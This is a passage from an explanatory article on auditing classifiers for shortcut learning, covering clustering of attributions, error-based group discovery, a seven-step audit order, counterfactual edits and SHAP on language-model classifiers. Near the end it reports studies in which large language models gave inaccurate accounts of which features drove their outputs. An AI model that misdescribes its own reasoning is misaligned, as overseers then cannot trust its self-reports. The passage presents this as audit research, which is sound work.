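- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It alters images until the network's answer changes, asks a teacher whether the correct answer has really changed, and adds the images for which it hasn't to the training data.

The table shows average test accuracies over the five datasets with usable labels:

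| Repair | All groups, true labels | All groups, SpRAy labels | Worst group, true labels | Worst group, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 69.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| CFKD (uses no labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

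On average, SpRAy's labels kept much of the benefit of true labels, but the averages exclude the four datasets where SpRAy gave no usable labels, and accuracy fell in some of the cases they include. On asymmetric Camelyon17, P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 65.3% with true labels but lowered it to 32.2% with SpRAy's labels. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels lowered average accuracy over all groups from 72.5% to 68.8%.

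Small differences in these results mean little. The SpRAy labels for symmetric Squares were nearly perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. The researchers chose among versions of each repair by validation accuracy, which is unreliable with two images per rare group, and wrong labels made the choice harder. On symmetric Smiling, one RR-ClArC version trained with SpRAy's labels did almost as well as the best version trained with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse one.

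CFKD had the best average over all groups on six of the nine datasets. However, its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, not a human expert. An expert would have to judge about 4,000 images per dataset, because there are four altered images for each original. That may still be worthwhile when nobody knows what the shortcut is, because the expert only has to recognise the correct class.

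### What a cluster proves

A cluster is a set of examples with similar scores. It may reflect a real subtype, such as Alzheimer's patients with different test results, or a shortcut, such as the copyright tag, and a person still has to judge which.

Clusters can also be artifacts of the tools. UMAP sometimes draws separate clusters where the data have none, and in Delzer and Bender's plots it often split a majority group into pieces. The attribution method can create clusters too. If it highlights watermarks regardless of what the model has learned, as Gradient SHAP did, watermarked images might cluster together even when the model barely uses the watermark. Changing the suspected feature and checking the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, can show whether the model relies on that feature.

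The more serious problem is that a shortcut shared by nearly every example forms no separate cluster. If all 500 ill patients had a tag, every heatmap would mark the same corner and the eigenvalues would indicate a single cluster, as they did for the network that recognised horses properly. The number of clusters therefore can't show whether a model's single rule is good or bad.

In the actual pneumonia data, the 490 tagged patients form the main cluster and the ten untagged patients form the unusual one. An auditor who looks only for small, unusual clusters would examine the patients whose images don't contain the shortcut. The copyright tag in the horse photographs was easier to find partly because four fifths of the photographs didn't have it.

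In almost every boat photograph, the Fisher vector classifier used a shortcut, recognising the boat by the water around it. SpRAy found one or two weakly separated clusters of boats, but an average of all the boat heatmaps also showed the reliance on water, with high scores along the bottom of the picture. Auditors should look at the largest cluster, or the class average, as well as the outliers.

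### Finding groups from errors or internal activity

Another way to find neglected groups is to look at the model's mistakes. Just Train Twice, a method that Delzer and Bender describe but did not test, trains a weak model, treats the examples it gets wrong as members of rare groups, and gives those examples more weight when training the final model. In the pneumonia data, this would pick out both small groups exactly, because they make up all 20 of the model's errors.

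It works less well if the network has memorised its training data. Seven of Delzer and Bender's nine networks made no training errors at all, so only a weaker model or new images could reveal the rare groups. Their validation results suggest how well new images would work. Each symmetric dataset had 200 validation images, four of them from rare groups, and the reported accuracies imply the following errors:

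| Symmetric dataset | Validation errors | Errors from rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 5 | 4 |
| Smiling | 12 | 4 |
| Blond | 16 | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 2 |

Rare groups made up 2% of the images but between 12.5% and 100% of the errors. On Camelyon17, where SpRAy struggled, a list of two errors would have led to one rare group but missed the other, because both errors came from the same group. A list of errors also doesn't show what the examples have in common, and ordinary mistakes can outnumber the informative ones, as they did for Blond.

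Errors can't reveal a shortcut that always gives the right answer in the available data. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their two classifiers' performance class by class, and the largest differences were for birds, dogs and sheep. Horses, boats and aeroplanes, where the heatmaps had exposed shortcuts, did not stand out. Comparing performance on photographs with and without hurdles was also misleading. Both classifiers did better when there was a hurdle, but the heatmaps indicated that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself. The network used the horse and rider, which looked different in mid-jump.

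A third approach clusters embeddings, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that search embeddings for directions that might represent a bandage or a scanner's colour cast. These methods need no labels, but a person must work out what each direction represents, and the directions may not match the shortcut. An embedding can also include information that the network doesn't use for its prediction, whereas attributions are meant to measure what it does use.

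The model's internal activity is more helpful once an auditor has found a few examples of a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues compute the direction in this activity that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, then rank all the other images by how far the model's activity on them points in that direction. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects the labels, and the program recomputes the direction. A small cluster from SpRAy can serve as the starting set, even if it doesn't contain every affected image.

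## How should an audit combine attributions with other tests?

Heatmaps, bar charts and clusters of explanations can all suggest that a classifier uses a shortcut, and all of them can be wrong about the model. An audit can allow for this by computing the attributions after tests that use the labels and before tests that change the input. One sensible order has seven steps:

| Step | Question it answers | Error it guards against |
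|---|---|---|
| 1. List acceptable and suspect features | Which features are valid reasons for this label? | Inventing a justification for whatever the explanation highlights |
| 2. Measure accuracy in each group | Does the model fail where the suspect feature and the label disagree? | Trusting a high average |
| 3. Explain inputs that contain the suspect feature, for the class it favours | Does the feature score highly where it could matter? | Missing a shortcut because the explained inputs lack it |
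| 4. Repeat with other seeds, settings and reference data | Does the score depend on arbitrary choices? | Mistaking a quirk of one run for a fact about the model |
| 5. Explain a model known not to use the feature | Would the feature score highly anyway? | A false alarm about a conspicuous feature |
| 6. Add, remove or swap the feature | Does the output change, and for how many inputs? | Believing an unfaithful explanation |
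| 7. Test on data from another source | Does the model still work where the shortcut fails? | Overlooking shortcuts that nobody suspected |

### Before computing any attributions

For the pneumonia classifier, the auditor would list lung opacity as acceptable and the scanner tag as suspect. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as reliance, such as more than 5% of predictions changing when the tag is removed. Judging afterwards is risky, since most of Müller and Klausing's participants did not rate an AI lower for using irrelevant scenery.

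Artefacts from earlier audits are a good starting point for the list. Pahde and colleagues looked for rulers, bandages and skin markings in photographs of skin lesions, insertion tubes in images of the gut, and pacemakers in chest X-rays. The list needs a medical expert because some artefacts do predict the diagnosis. Pacemakers, for example, are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, but they are not a sign that the heart is enlarged.

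The next step is to measure accuracy by group. The pneumonia model gets all ten images wrong in each of the two small groups, and ten images are enough to reveal a failure this large. If the model's true accuracy on ill patients without a tag were 26%, it would get all ten wrong only about 5% of the time. But the result does not show that the tag is the cause. In a real hospital, ill patients without a tag might have milder disease, or their scanner might produce fainter images.

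### Computing and checking the attributions

The auditor should now explain the model's "ill" output on images that have a tag, as Adebayo and colleagues advise for confirming a visible shortcut with attributions. In a two-class model, the attribution scores for "healthy" are the same numbers with opposite signs. A model that covers many diagnoses needs a separate explanation for each, and the tag may matter for only one.

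A few explanations cannot support a claim about the whole model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose writing each claim as a rule and measuring how often it holds. In one sentence they explained with SHAP, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 towards a positive verdict. The rule that even more positive words score at least as high held for only 3.1% of them. To make the rule right 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to anything from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be of much use to an auditor. In the pneumonia data, the rule "the tag scores at least 0.38" holds for 442 of the 500 tagged images, and "the tag scores higher than the opacity" holds for all 500.

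The auditor then changes the explanation's random seed, settings and reference data one at a time, because a single bad choice, such as using only tagged images as reference data, can hide the shortcut. Retraining the model with new seeds shows whether the training procedure tends to produce the shortcut, but the audited model may still use the tag even if the retrained copies do not. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of work on colorectal cancer, warns that explanations may also change with image preprocessing, hospital and model updates. An audit of one version therefore may not apply to the next.

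A high score can be a false alarm, because some attribution methods highlight conspicuous marks regardless of what the model has learned. Comparing the audited model with one that ignores the tag guards against this. OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, automates this comparison using Grad-CAM heatmaps. They train a reference model on data in which the suspect attribute is unrelated to the label, and another model to predict the attribute. For all three models, they rank image regions by importance. They then measure how closely the audited model's ranking follows the attribute model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking explains.

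In one test, researchers audited models trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Sex predicted the label in 99.5% of the training images. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, and they fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the training data. Accuracy in the worst group had already revealed the bias, but the heatmaps also showed where in the image the models behaved like predictors of sex.

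The hardest part is getting enough data to train the reference model. Achara and colleagues used 2,500 X-rays from each group, whereas the audited models were trained on only 25 from each small group. An organisation with thousands of examples from each small group could often use the reference model instead of the audited one.

OSCAR summarises all the images in one ranking, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the models image by image and groups images with similar patterns. Error rates differed between the groups, so an auditor could use the groups to find subsets that contained a large share of the model's errors. The models' performance fell substantially when the researchers covered the regions that the method had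 linked to the real task, which confirmed that the models used those regions.

### Changing the suspect feature

When an ill patient's image shows both the opacity and the tag, removing the tag lowers the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.15 and changes the verdict to "healthy". Switching the tag in all 1,000 images, by removing it where present and adding it where absent, changes every verdict, while switching the opacity in the same way changes none.

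A direct edit is stronger evidence of reliance than an attribution. LIME and SHAP also change inputs, but they combine many outputs into one score, so opposite effects can cancel or credit can shift to a related feature. With a direct edit, the auditor compares just two outputs and can look at the edited image. The result is also easier to act on, because it shows how many patients would get a different diagnosis without the tag. The tag's SHAP score of 0.389 does not show whether the diagnosis would change.

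Attributions help the auditor decide what to edit. *DocVCE* (2025) describes a program that alters scanned documents until a classifier's prediction changes. In some cases, inserting or deleting an identification number was enough. An earlier study had used attributions to find the same reliance on identification numbers, and the edits confirmed it.

An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because a model that can recognise the scanner from either the tag or the image's contrast may give the same output when only the tag is removed. The auditor should therefore also change both together.

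### When an edit misleads

Covering the tag with a grey rectangle removes the tag but also adds a rectangle. Delzer and Bender point out that neural networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. The covered image may therefore be an adversarial example, in which a meaningless alteration happens to change the model's prediction. The auditor can instead fill the tagged corner with a patch from a real scan that has no tag, and cover an equally large patch elsewhere as a control. Pasting the tag onto healthy patients' images is another good test, because such images could occur in practice.

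*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that edited images don't need to be medically plausible in an audit, because the aim is to understand the classifier, not the disease. This is partly right, because if a grey rectangle changes the classifier's answer, the classifier does respond to grey rectangles. But an auditor who wants to know how the classifier responds to tags needs an edit that changes only the tag.

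Image generators can produce more realistic edits, but they may change other things too. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided generators often rely on biases in their training data, so even a small edit can cause unintended changes.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a generator to add one of six conditions to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing diagnostic models on the edited images. Adding one condition also changed the models' predictions for the others, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. However, an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to gain only fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images for each of the other conditions. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images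 may therefore be correct rather than relying on a shortcut. The evidence for shortcuts is stronger for conditions that the generator rarely added by accident.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, avoided part of this problem by including an unbiased model. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a stronger link than the last between the fluid and the view (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest). Then they used a generator to swap the view in each image.

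The swap changed 11% of the unbiased classifier's predictions and 47% of the most biased one's. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut. The 11% is a baseline for how often predictions change without the shortcut. Some of those changes probably came from the generator. In a separate test, another classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of images after a view swap, although that classifier also makes mistakes.

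An audit can also miss a shortcut if an edit fails. Xing and colleagues' generator succeeded only 73% of the time when adding or removing medical devices, such as tubes.

### Suspects that are not a region or a column

A scan's view and brightness and the patient's sex affect the whole image, so no single patch represents them. The auditor can easily test brightness by rescaling the pixel values and running the model again. To test sex or view, the auditor can use a generator to produce a counterfactual image, which shows how the same scan might have looked if only that attribute had been different.

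Concept activation can also test for such an attribute, because it uses a direction in the network's internal activity rather than a place in the image. To find shortcuts that nobody has identified yet, the auditor can look for unusual clusters in that activity. In a skin-cancer model, Pahde and colleagues found that clustering relevance scores from an inner layer grouped the images with rulers together, while clustering ordinary heatmaps did not. When they planted an artificial increase in brightness in chest X-rays, clustering the heatmaps worked well, but a map of the network's neurons did not show the shortcut clearly, so an auditor should try more than one method. The clustering used layer-wise relevance propagation, not LIME or SHAP.

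A network can represent an attribute without relying on it. In one of the X-ray tests by Achara and colleagues, a simple classifier could predict sex from the biased model's internal activity with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was 0.91 for the balanced reference model, which did much better on its worst group. Removing the direction for sex from the biased models did not affect their performance, even though their low worst-group accuracy suggested a shortcut. Sex may have been represented in several directions, so a model could still rely on it even if removing one direction has no effect.

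### Testing on data from another source

At a hospital whose scanners print no tags, the pneumonia model would call every patient healthy. If one patient in ten were ill, its accuracy would still be 90%. A model that used only opacity would also be 90% accurate, but it would find 90% of the ill patients, while the tag model would find none. The auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients.

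This step can expose shortcuts that were not on the list, unless the new hospital has the same ones. Many developers skip it. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* found that most of the studies it covered lacked a clearly independent, prospective group of patients from elsewhere.

Attributions can help explain a drop in accuracy, which accuracy scores alone can't do. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-written text from 30 features such as vocabulary and readability. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 on one collection but fell substantially on texts from other collections and other AI generators. SHAP showed that the most influential features differed markedly between the two training collections. Much of the human writing in one was fiction,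 while the other drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

The researchers conclude that the detectors often relied on the style of a particular collection. The different SHAP rankings and the drop in performance together make this a likely explanation. The rankings alone would not prove it, because two sound models can use different valid features, but they also show which features to change next.

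*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a similar audit of a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector mistook an AI-written news story for human writing, and the invented surname "Harding" had the largest SHAP score towards "human", 0.024. A score that small is unlikely to decide the verdict alone, so a follow-up test should replace all the specific names together. The detector also flagged 17% of human-written Wikipedia texts as AI-written.

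### Classifiers built on large language models

The main obstacle to using SHAP on large language models is the number of runs, because every altered input requires another one. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models from 2024 to estimate probabilities from financial records, such as the chance that a borrower would repay a loan. They estimated that Kernel SHAP would need about 2,205 runs for a record with 21 features. To reduce this to about 440 runs per record, they added the features in only four random orders, with five reference points, which gives only a rough estimate. Explaining 250 records this way takes 110,000 runs, while changing one suspect feature in the same records and comparing the outputs takes 500 runs.

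For text, the auditor must also choose what counts as a feature. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that scoring larger units usually takes far fewer model runs than scoring individual tokens (words or pieces of words).

The choice between scoring single words and whole phrases also affects the findings. *Reversing Causal Assumptions* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025) used a small language model to estimate an American football team's chance of winning from its fans' comments. The word "game" had a SHAP score of −0.006, but the phrase "bad game" had −0.022. An auditor should choose units that match the suspected feature, for example by keeping each full name together when testing whether a model reacts to people's names.

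Asking the model what it used takes less work, but the answer may be wrong. AlMarri and colleagues asked their models whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. Depending on the model, the answers matched the direction of the SHAP scores for 25% to 57% of features, while guessing would match 33%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the question was about each feature's impact on the task in general, not about what the model had done.

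*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tested explanations more directly, on models that rate the quality of teaching from lesson transcripts. The researchers removed highly ranked sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript. For BERT-type models, SHAP's rankings were more faithful than the reasons large language models gave. Removing the sentences a large language model had named caused smaller and often unstable changes, even in that model's own ratings. The test favours SHAP somewhat, because SHAP also calculates its scores by removing text.
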